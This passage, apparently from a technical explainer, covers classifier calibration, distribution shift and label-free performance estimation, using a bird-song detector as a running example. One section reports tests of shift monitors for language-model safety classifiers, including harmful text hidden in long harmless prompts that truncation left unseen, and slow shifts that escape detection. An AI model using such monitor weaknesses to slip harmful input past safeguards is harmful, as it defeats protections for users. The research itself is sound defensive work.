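One stricter requirement is calibration for each class separately. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence. It predicts "not the target" 900 times and is right 92% of the time, and it predicts "target" 100 times and is right 72% of the time. Its pooled accuracy is 90%, but its "target" predictions are overconfident by 18 percentage points.

Checking calibration separately for each class reveals differences between classes and requires no labels beyond the categories. It does not reveal differences within a class, so a difference between groups A and B would go unnoticed if both belonged to the same class.

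### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Among the members of a group that receive a score v, the average true probability must be within a tolerance α of v.

Their algorithm looks for a group and score level where the score differs from the observed frequency. It corrects those scores and repeats the search until no gap exceeds the tolerance. In the example above, it would change group A's scores to 95% and group B's to 65%. Unlike temperature or Platt scaling, it can reorder predictions, because it uses group membership as well as the score.

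The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- Someone must specify the groups, or a family of rules that defines them, in advance.
- A program must be able to tell from the input whether it belongs to a group.
- Each group must make up at least a share γ of the inputs.

The number of labelled examples the algorithm needs is at most proportional to:

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Adding groups therefore raises this bound on sample size only slightly, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Lowering the minimum share from 50% to 1% multiplies it by about 350. The similar species makes up only 1% of non-target clips at the first bird site, so checking calibration on it there could take a very large sample.

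The ecologists would also need a rule for recognising the similar species. A reliable rule would nearly solve the original problem, but a cruder one may be enough. In the two-feature example, the group "rhythm below zero" contains both the similar species and unrelated sounds, but only the similar species gets high scores. A few labelled clips of that species would reveal the gap at those scores, but without any in the calibration data, the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

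Multicalibration can also protect against some covariate shifts. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyse this using a weight w(x), which is how many times as common an input x is in the new setting as in the source setting. If f(x) is the score and y the outcome, then:

average of y − f(x) in the new setting = average of w(x) × (y − f(x)) in the source setting

When group B grows from 50% to 90% of inputs, w is 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B. With every score at 80%, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 15 = −12 points, which matches the table. If the scores are correct within each group, both terms are zero for any mix of the groups.

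In general, the average error stays small if the listed groups can be combined to approximate w. The result assumes that p(y|x) does not change and that every kind of input in the new setting also occurs in the source setting, so it does not cover new categories. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the approach to some cases where confounding changes p(y|x).

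Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of classifiers, some multicalibrated classifier has a mean squared error at most 6α higher than the best one in the set. In simulations by Ye and Li, dividing the data into more groups and score ranges improved calibration but could slightly increase overall error, especially when each division held few examples. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable classifier exists, while Ye and Li had to fit theirs to limited data.

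*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that multicalibration is even harder to achieve with more than two classes. It describes a weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, which only requires each group's average score to match its average outcome. Overconfidence at high scores can cancel out underconfidence at low ones, so a multiaccurate classifier can still make many confident errors.

### Calibration in several environments

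Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require a classifier to be calibrated in each environment, such as each hospital that supplied data. Suppose 85% of patients with a score of 90% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The score may look perfectly calibrated when the hospitals' data are pooled, but the difference suggests that it depends on features whose link to the illness varies between hospitals.

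A classifier that is calibrated in several environments is also calibrated in any mixture of them. To go beyond mixtures, Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated in enough environments must give no weight to shortcut features. Their theorem for two categories assumes the following:

- The target is equally common in every environment, so there is no label shift.
- Within each category, the features follow normal distributions. Those of the stable features are the same everywhere, while those of the shortcut features can change.
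- The number of environments is more than twice the number of shortcut features, and the environments differ in enough ways.
- Calibration is exact, as if the data were unlimited.

With 10 shortcut features, this requires at least 21 environments. It also requires a record of which environment each example came from, but the shortcuts don't have to be identified.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks, where the theorem does not apply. They compared ordinary training with three additions: isotonic regression on data pooled from all environments, isotonic regression that minimises the error in the worst environment, and further training with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. The table shows accuracy in places that supplied no training data.

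| Test | Ordinary training | Pooled regression | Worst-environment regression | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |

Isotonic regression can change accuracy by moving the threshold at which the answer switches from "no tumour" to "tumour". On the tumour images, pooled regression did as well as the version that accounted for each hospital, so calibration across environments does not explain that part of the gain. Results from ordinary training also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The satellite results are stronger evidence, since the penalty added 11.5 points and the standard deviations were below 2. Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation for the method, not a full justification.

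### Abstaining when confidence is low

In selective classification, a classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Lowering coverage usually raises average accuracy, but accuracy may improve mainly for groups on which the classifier already did well.

The Stanford AI Lab describes tests of this by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) on five datasets with known shortcuts. Average accuracy rose reliably as coverage fell. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

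- In recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell.
- In tests on birds, chest X-rays and toxic comments, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It never rose by more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the results were noisy.
- In judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose slowly and did not reach 80% until coverage was very low.

The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut was again the chest drain. Abstention helped little with patients who had the condition but did not yet have a drain.

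Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using each prediction's margin, which equals its confidence if the prediction is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. When a model abstains on low-confidence predictions, it removes those with margins near zero. For many common distributions of margins, accuracy on the remaining predictions then rises if the model was at least 50% accurate when it answered every case, and falls if it was less accurate than that.

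Suppose the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1.

| | Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | 1 | 84% | 96% |
| Weaker group | −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

The gap between the groups grows from 53 to 78 points. In the weaker group, most confident predictions are wrong, so removing the hesitant ones raises the error rate. By the same reasoning, abstention would probably not have helped with the unseen big cats in Su and colleagues' study, where accuracy was 5%.

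Abstention also became less useful under shift in Lehmann and colleagues' tests. When the models abstained on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the damage increased, and a few models did worse than without abstention. Part of this decline was unavoidable because overall accuracy was so low. At the highest cloud level, accuracy averaged 15%, so even if every discarded image had been misclassified, it would have risen by less than 2 points.

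A second measure in the same study, which is less affected by this problem, compares the ranking of predictions by confidence with an ideal ranking across all levels of coverage. It is zero when the two rankings are equally good. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third cloud level, so confidence was a worse guide to which predictions were wrong. The corruptions were artificial, and the study kept the pretrained part of each model fixed, so fully retrained models might behave differently.

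Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked more evenly across groups when the classifier was already about equally accurate in all of them. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss in the worst group, can help produce such a classifier. Like group-balanced training, it requires group labels.

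## What can be detected without labels from the new setting

Recalibration and multicalibration need labelled examples, but unlabelled inputs from the new setting are much easier to collect. The ecologists can leave a recorder at the second site for a month and get thousands of clips without listening to any of them. Many methods use such inputs to warn of a shift or to estimate a classifier's accuracy.

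### Three kinds of method

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift test | A batch of source inputs and a batch of new ones, without labels | Compares the two distributions | An alarm or no alarm |
| Novelty score | One new input | Measures how unusual the input is for the classifier | A score for that input |
| Accuracy estimate | Labelled source examples and unlabelled new inputs | Uses confidence, or agreement between models, to predict errors | An accuracy for the whole batch |

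The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a common test for shift, compares the distribution of one number, such as the classifier's score, in two batches. For every possible score, it finds the share of each batch at or below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The bird detector flags about 5% of clips at the first site and 16% at the second, so the largest gap is at least 11 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, a gap must be about 19 points to be significant with 100 clips per site, but only 6 points with 1,000.

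Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares many features at once. It measures whether inputs are more similar to others in their own batch than to those in the other batch. It can detect a change in the classifier's internal features even when the scores stay the same.

The simplest novelty score is the highest softmax score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for errors and inputs from outside the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such scores measure the classifier's uncertainty, which is different from whether the input is unfamiliar. For example, a faint song from a familiar bird can get a low score, and a song from an unfamiliar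 bird can get a high one. Su and colleagues' results on unseen subtypes showed a similar problem with scores based on distance.

Researchers also usually test whether novelty scores identify outliers, not errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier that separates apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label an ape of an unseen breed but mislabel an ordinary bear. The standard test rewards a novelty score for accepting the mislabeled bear. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods by how well they caught errors, the classifier's highest softmax score did best overall.

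Accuracy estimates use several kinds of calculation:

- Importance weighting gives each labelled source example a weight equal to how many times as common such inputs are in the new setting, then computes accuracy on the weighted examples.
- Difference of confidences treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy.
- Agreement methods compare the predictions of several models, since at least one must be wrong whenever two of them disagree.

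The difference-of-confidences method would have missed most of the drop in accuracy that Su and colleagues' networks showed on unseen subtypes. Agreement methods can fail because models trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It works as follows:

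1. Run the finished classifier on labelled validation examples from the source setting and compute its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these examples with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
4. Use the share of these inputs with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 validation clips right, average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold t so that 100 of those clips have confidence below it. If 1,800 of 10,000 new clips then fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The 100 low-confidence validation clips don't have to be the 100 misclassified ones, because only the totals must match. Rescaling all the confidences with an increasing function doesn't change the estimate, so ATC doesn't need calibrated scores.

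The bird detector shows what can go wrong. Its confidence is the score of the answer it gives, "target" or "not the target". Suppose the confidence is below t for 10% of clips with the target, 10% of clips with the similar species and 0.4% of clips with unrelated sounds. The table gives the counts for 100,000 clips at each site.

| | First site, errors | First site, below t | Second site, errors | Second site, below t |
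|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Similar species only | 380 | 95 | 11,400 | 2,850 |
| Unrelated sounds only | 94 | 376 | 67 | 266 |
| Total | 974 | 971 | 11,967 | 3,616 |

ATC estimates 99.0% accuracy at the first site, which matches the actual accuracy. At the second site, it estimates 96.4%, but the actual accuracy is 88.0%. The first estimate is correct only because ATC counts too few errors for the similar species and too many for unrelated sounds, and these mistakes cancel out. When the similar species is common, the undercount is much larger than the overcount.

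Garg and colleagues also found larger estimation errors in tests with new subpopulations than under other shifts.

### Identical inputs with different labels

Suppose the ecologists have not listened to any clips from the second site. They know only that the detector reports the target in 16% of them, up from 5% at the first site. Either of two changes could explain the increase.

| Per 100,000 clips | Target more common | Similar species more common |
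|---|---|---|
| Clips with the target | 17,300 | 5,000 |
| Reports | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| True reports | 15,600 | 4,500 |
| Precision | 97% | 28% |

If the two species also get similar scores, the ecologists cannot tell from the scores alone which change took place. They might still find out by measuring another feature of the recordings, such as rhythm.

Garg and colleagues prove a more general result that applies even to methods that use every detail of the input. Accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if the labelled source data and the new inputs together determine p(y|x) there, which they don't without an assumption about the shift. This holds for any amount of data.

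The two most familiar assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, can imply different error rates for the same unlabeled data. In an invented example, half the source clips contain the target species, and 20% of the clips in each category are so faint that the species sound identical. The new setting has 8% clear targets, 20% faint clips and 72% clear non-targets. A pure label shift could produce this mix if the target now occurred in 10% of clips, in which case a tenth of the faint clips would contain it. Under a covariate shift, half of the faint clips would contain it, as in the source. A detector that reports every faint clip as the target would have an error rate of 18% under label shift and 10% under covariate shift.

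Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar conclusion for prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of one. They require the set to contain the true label for a chosen share, such as 90%, of the inputs in every class. Their proof compares two settings with identical inputs but different labels. Some inputs in one region belong to a given class in both settings, while inputs in another region belong to that class in only one setting.

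A method without labels has to treat both settings alike. If it leaves the class out of its sets in the second region, it misses too many members of the class in one setting, and if it includes the class, its sets are needlessly large in the other. Listing every label would always meet the requirement but would give the user no information.

More unlabelled inputs would only make the count of inputs in each region more precise. Han and colleagues note that the result does not rule out guarantees without labels when a known assumption, such as a pure label shift, connects the two settings.

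### The assumption that a confusable category breaks

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that p(y|x) stays the same. Whether this holds for a confusable category depends on what x stands for.

If x is the whole recording, the assumption can hold, because the similar species' song has the same correct label at both sites. Importance weighting could then work in principle. Clips of the similar species are 30 times as common at the second site, so the 380 errors on them at the first site would count as 11,400. With the other clips also weighted to match the second site, the estimated accuracy would be 88.0%, which is correct.

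This calculation weights labelled clips from the source setting, so those clips must include the similar species. The weights must also be based on features that separate the two species.

If x is only the detector's answer, the assumption fails. Reports are 3.2 times as common at the second site, so weighting by the detector's answer multiplies both true and false reports by 3.2. The estimated precision therefore stays at 90%, while the actual precision falls to 28%. The estimated accuracy is 98.0%. ATC has the same weakness. A confusable category changes how often predictions with a given confidence are right, and ATC cannot detect this change because it uses only confidence.

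Some papers on label-free detectors list the shifts their detectors do not cover. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents CALD, a detector for PFNs, which are pretrained models for tabular data. The paper lists concept shift, a change in p(y|x), as undetectable without test labels. CALD also does not cover pure label shifts. It covers new categories only partly, by treating them as inputs far from the training data, but confusable inputs are usually not that far away.

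### A benchmark of ten methods

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways to predict performance without labels from the new setting, using 29 test datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the models by predicted performance and by actual accuracy, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeds 0.7.

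The table gives results for seven of the datasets.

| Test dataset | What differs from training | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificially damaged images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Image backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0 |
| TerraInc | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |
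| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 | 1 |

Nearly all the methods worked on the damaged images in CIFAR-10-C, the kind that earlier studies had mostly relied on. None worked on either wildlife camera dataset. One method, MDE, had a negative correlation on most datasets, which lowers the averages.

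The last three datasets each consist of the subgroup that goes against a shortcut in the training data, and they had the lowest averages of the 29. On CheXpert, five methods had correlations below −0.5, so a hospital that used one of them to choose a model would tend to choose a poor one. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A model that associates blond hair with women labels blond men "not blond" with high confidence. If some models rely on this shortcut more than others, the most confident models may also be the least accurate.

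Another possible explanation is that each of these subgroups contains only one category, which disadvantages methods that expect roughly the same mix of categories as in the source setting. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a control analysis on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They tested each of its seven categories separately, so each test still had only one category, but no strong shortcut. They used only the five methods that do not need a mix of categories.

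The average correlation of these methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every category. In the published figures for the shortcut datasets, the same five methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. A single category is therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the shortcut probably plays a large part. The control is imperfect because PACS also has different images and a different kind of shift.

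Predicted accuracy can correlate highly with actual accuracy and still be far from it. For example, a method could rank 30 models perfectly and overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 points.

### The suitability filter

A user with only one classifier needs to know whether it is accurate enough, not how it ranks against others. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each input, such as the highest softmax score and the gap between the top two logits. A small model, fitted on labelled source data, converts these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct. A statistical test then compares the average probability on the user's data with the average on the source test data. The filter outputs "suitable" if the test can rule out a fall larger than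 the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

A false positive here means that the filter outputs "suitable" when accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. The researchers set the margin to zero and the significance level to 5%.

| User data | Correct decisions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, as in the source setting | 82% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, shifted | 92% | 1.8% |
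| Cell images, as in the source setting | 100% | 0.0% |
| Cell images, shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, as in the source setting | 93% | 0.2% |

On the satellite images, the filter never output "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. This result comes from about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. However, all the satellite experiments reuse the same 46 samples of user data and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent experiments would.

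The filter relies on correctness probabilities that are well calibrated on both the source data and the user's data. Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee on the false positive rate is possible without this calibration. They designed the filter for covariate shifts and suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the user. The bird detector's accuracy fell by 11 points, but the ATC estimate fell by less than 3. If the filter's estimate fell equally little, the filter could accept the detector at a margin of 5 points.

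### Online detection for four safety classifiers

Some monitors check for shift as inputs arrive. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. The monitor used the KS test to compare each classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream.

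Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in Singlish. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, which covered four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and there was no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. Both conditions were met in 86.8% of runs.

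| Classifier | False alarm rate | Average delay, by kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 25–35 prompts |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 28–94 prompts |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 28–86 prompts |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 24–37 prompts |

The false alarm rate is the share of 500-prompt streams without a shift that still set off an alarm. These rates are not fully independent estimates, because Leong set the alarm thresholds using some of the same prompts.

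In a further test with DeBERTa, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing. The threshold had been set on a narrower range of prompts, so ordinary variety was flagged as a shift. Leong concludes that users need to set the threshold on representative traffic.

The study measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would also set off the alarm. One kind of shift hid harmful text inside long harmless passages, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text for 200 of these 300 prompts. The monitor still detected this shift.

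Gradual changes are harder to detect. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts came from the shifted group, the KS monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of streams only when that group made up about 20% or more of the new prompts. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate with a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts. A confusable category that makes up a few percent of inputs could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

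### When an alarm is useful

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model's expected loss rises too far above its level in the source setting. A test on inputs or scores cannot measure this loss directly. If the bird detector's target becomes more common, such a test raises an alarm even though precision improves.

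The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the target leaves the first site and the similar species rises to about 12% of clips. The detector still reports about 5% of clips, but every report is now false. A monitor that tracks only the number of reports would raise no alarm.

Some recent methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models and report few false alarms under shifts that did not reduce performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The second model could miss those errors if its training data contain few confusable inputs. The same paper criticises recent detectors for not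 connecting an alarm to any response.

An alarm is most useful when normal variation rarely causes one and someone can investigate it. Sometimes the cause is visible without labels, as when a damaged microphone distorts every clip. Otherwise, an alarm is a good reason to stop relying on the source results for these inputs and to label a sample of them. The ecologists could listen to 50 random reports from the second site. They would expect about 49 to be correct if the target had become more common, but only 14 if the similar species had. Until they have checked this sample, they could hold back conclusions that depend on the new reports.

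An alarm does not justify an automatic correction. After each alarm, Leong's system reweighted its calibration examples to resemble the new prompts and used them to adjust its prediction sets. For Llama Guard 3, paraphrased prompts reduced the share of sets that contained the true label by 71.5 points, and reweighting restored only 1.5. In three of the four classifiers, the method gave nearly every calibration example the same minimum weight, so it hardly adapted to the new prompts. Simplifying the classifiers' internal features before reweighting helped with one kind of shift in the two classifiers where Leong measured it. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all counted as harmful, so reweighting could not supply the missing labelled examples of harmful prompts.

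## Measuring confident errors with labelled samples

The ecologists could listen to 50 random reports from the second site to estimate roughly how many of the site's reports are false. But they could not use this sample to work out how many target songs the detector misses, or how it would perform at a third site with a different mix of birds. For that, they need a separate error rate for each confusable category.

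### A validation plan

The ecologists could proceed in this order:

1. List the confusable categories. Bird guides name species with similar songs, and false reports from earlier tests may add others.
2. Collect a sample of each category without looking at the detector's scores. If they choose clips of the similar species because the detector reported them, the measured error rate will be 100%.
3. Label a random sample of high-scoring clips from the new setting, and add any new source of false reports to the list.
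4. For each category, calculate the share of clips that the detector reports as the target.
5. Estimate each category's share of the non-target clips in the new setting, and use these shares as the weights in the weighted sum for the false positive rate.

Estimating the shares requires only a small number of labels from the new setting. If 30 of 100 random non-target clips from the second site contain the similar species, its share is between 21% and 40% with 95% confidence. With an error rate of 40% for that species and 0.1% for other sounds, the pooled false positive rate is then between 8.5% and 16%.

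### Why a random sample is weak

Suppose the ecologists instead label 1,000 random non-target clips from the first site. The similar species makes up 1% of them, so only about 10 clips contain it. If the detector wrongly reports the target in 4 of those 10, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The table shows how larger samples narrow this interval and the resulting range for precision at the second site, if we treat the other figures in the example as known.

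| Clips of the similar species | False reports | 95% interval for the error rate | Implied precision at the second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12%–74% | 18%–56% |
| 100 | 40 | 30%–50% | 24%–34% |
| 300 | 120 | 34%–46% | 26%–31% |

The pooled rate from the same random sample has a much narrower interval, 0.2% to 1.2%, based on 5 false reports in 1,000 clips. It is a fair estimate for the first site, but the rate at the second site is 12.1%.

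Finding 100 clips of the similar species by random sampling at the first site would mean labelling about 10,000 non-target clips. It would take much less labelling to find 100 in recordings from a place where the species is common.

A sample with no errors can also be misleading. If the true error rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% when n is 299, so the ecologists need 299 clips without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, ten error-free clips rule out only rates above 26%, and 100 rule out rates above 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995.

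These calculations assume independent examples, but clips of one bird singing from the same perch are likely to cause the same mistake. If there are m clips of each bird and the errors on two clips of the same bird have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 300 clips from 10 birds and a within-bird correlation of 0.2, the sample gives about as much information as 44 independent clips. Recording more birds would help more than recording the same birds for longer.

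### Choosing which clips to label

Once the ecologists have a list of categories, they must decide how to divide their labels between them. If they label nₖ clips from category k and know the shares wₖ, the variance of the estimated false positive rate is:

w₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + … + wₘ²fₘ(1 − fₘ)/nₘ

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖ × √(fₖ(1 − fₖ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. At the second site, this rule assigns 87% of the labels to the similar species, although that species makes up 30% of the non-target clips. With 400 labels, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of non-target clips.

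Neyman allocation requires rough estimates of the error rates in advance. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends grouping inputs by how well the model is predicted to do on them and sampling each group in proportion to its size. It suggests Neyman allocation only when those predictions are well calibrated. Confident errors violate this condition. If the ecologists predicted errors from the detector's confidence, they would expect few errors on the similar species and label too few of its clips.

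A simpler option is to divide the clips into bands by score, which requires no list of categories. Each labelled clip represents others in its band, so its weight is the number of clips in the band divided by the number labelled. In this invented example, the ecologists label 200 clips from each of three bands at the second site.

| Score band | Clips | Weight | Targets among 200 labelled | Estimated targets |
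|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as the target | 16,000 | 80 | 56 | 4,480 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Low | 74,000 | 370 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 4,880 targets, or 4.9% of clips. Without the weights, the estimate would be 11%, because the sample has a far larger share of high-scoring clips than the site does. The detector reported 4,480 of the estimated 4,880, so the estimated true positive rate is 92%.

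The estimate is least certain in the low band, where none of the 200 sampled clips contained the target. A single clip that did would have added 370 to the estimated total and lowered the estimated true positive rate to 85%. At 95% confidence, up to about 1,100 of the band's 74,000 clips could still contain the target, and the true positive rate could be as low as 75%.

Ecologists who label only the clips a detector reports cannot measure how many targets it missed. A detector would produce the same 4,500 true reports if it found 90% of 5,000 target clips or 30% of 15,000. Precision would be 28% in both cases, but the bird would be three times as common in the second.

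*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) shows how much weighted sampling can help when the target is rare. The task was to find paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of conversations with firms, where most paragraphs concern other subjects. The researchers divided the paragraphs into 10 groups and took 60 at random from each. The spread of the estimated true positive rate fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with weighted sampling, while the spread of the estimated precision fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. Both methods gave the right values on average.

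Inputs can also be sampled without bands. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) includes tests in which the chance of choosing an input is proportional to its score raised to a power, such as 0.25 or 0.5. With a power of 0.5, an input that scores 0.81 is nine times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.01, and with 0.25 it is three times as likely. Dividing each result by the chance of choosing that input removes the bias towards high scores.

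### Grouped splits and metadata baselines

Developers often set aside random examples as a test set. Clips from one site then end up in both the training set and the test set, and a detector can score well on the test by recognising the site's background noise. A grouped split puts all the examples from one site, source or topic in either the training set or the test set. With ten sites, the ecologists could train on eight, test on the other two, and repeat until they have tested on every site.

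Precision can differ greatly between samples. In Verma's audit of fake-news data, it was 99% on a random sample but 70% on subjects absent from training.

The average over sites can still hide a failure. A false positive rate of 2% at nine sites and 40% at the tenth averages 5.8%, so the ecologists should also report each site's rate. The number of sites matters more here than the number of clips. If the similar species is common at a tenth of all sites, ten randomly chosen sites have a 35% chance of including none where it is common. It takes 29 sites to reduce that chance below 5%. If none of the sampled sites has many of the similar species, no way of splitting the data will reveal the problem.

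A metadata baseline is a classifier that receives only facts about each file, such as its date, length or recorder model, and not its content. Suppose 95% of the target clips in a birdsong test come from one recorder and 95% of the other clips come from another. A baseline that uses only the recorder's serial number is 95% accurate, so a detector with 96% accuracy on the same test may have learned little about birdsong.

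A high baseline score means a shortcut is available, but the detector may not use it. The ecologists could check by measuring the detector's error rate on the exceptions, such as target clips from the recorder that mostly captured other sounds. A low baseline score rules out only shortcuts based on the fields the baseline received. A faint hum from one recorder, for example, might not appear in any of those fields.

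### Searching for categories nobody listed

A validation plan can miss categories that nobody thought of. Labelling random high-scoring clips finds the common ones, but can take many labels to find a rare one. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues published what they believed was the first algorithm for this search. It needs no access to the classifier's training data or inner workings, and searches only inputs that the classifier assigned to one important category with confidence above a chosen level (65% in their tests).

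The algorithm first groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then chooses one input at a time for a person to label. After trying every group once, it favours groups where it has found many errors, but adds a bonus for groups it has rarely tried. In a simplified version, which ignores labelling costs and the shrinking of groups as people label them, it chooses the group with the highest value of:

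share of errors found so far + √(2 × ln(total labels) / labels in this group)

Suppose a person has found 4 errors in 10 labels from group A and 10 errors in 20 labels from group B. The values are 0.40 + 0.82 = 1.22 for A and 0.50 + 0.58 = 1.08 for B. The algorithm chooses A next, even though B's error rate so far is higher.

The method assumes that errors are concentrated in certain groups and that the available features distinguish those groups, even if the classifier ignores these features. When Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on their cat and dog classifier, it repeatedly chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and used fewer labels on white cats, which the classifier had trained on. It also did better than choosing the images least similar to the training data, even though that approach had extra information.

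The error rate found in such a search can't be used to estimate the classifier's error rate, because the algorithm is designed to look where errors are common. The ecologists could use the search to extend their list of categories, but they would then need a fresh sample of each new category to measure its error rate.

Even a calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, so *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) proposes looking for places where errors are more frequent than the confidence implies. At 90% confidence, 50 reports should contain about 5 errors, so the 36 that the ecologists would find at the second site are strong evidence of overconfidence.

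Maurer and Bennette's search method gives each error a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence, so the reward for an error at 99% confidence is about 4.4 times that for one at 65%. The method also favours errors that are spread out over the data. They designed it partly in response to a method by Bansal and Weld. On four datasets, that earlier method did worse by Bansal and Weld's own measure than labelling the least confident predictions.

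More recent work calls such failing subgroups "error slices". *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which covers medical images, says that an attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, marks an error slice if inputs with the attribute have a much higher error rate than inputs of the same true category without it. Among the bird detector's non-target clips, the presence of the similar species is such an attribute, because the error rate is 40% when that species is present and 0.1% when it is absent.

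Methods for finding slices differ mainly in how they form the groups:

- Domino, as *CASPER* (2026) describes it, represents inputs and phrases by numbers on a common scale. It groups similar inputs while taking errors into account, then describes each group with the closest phrase.
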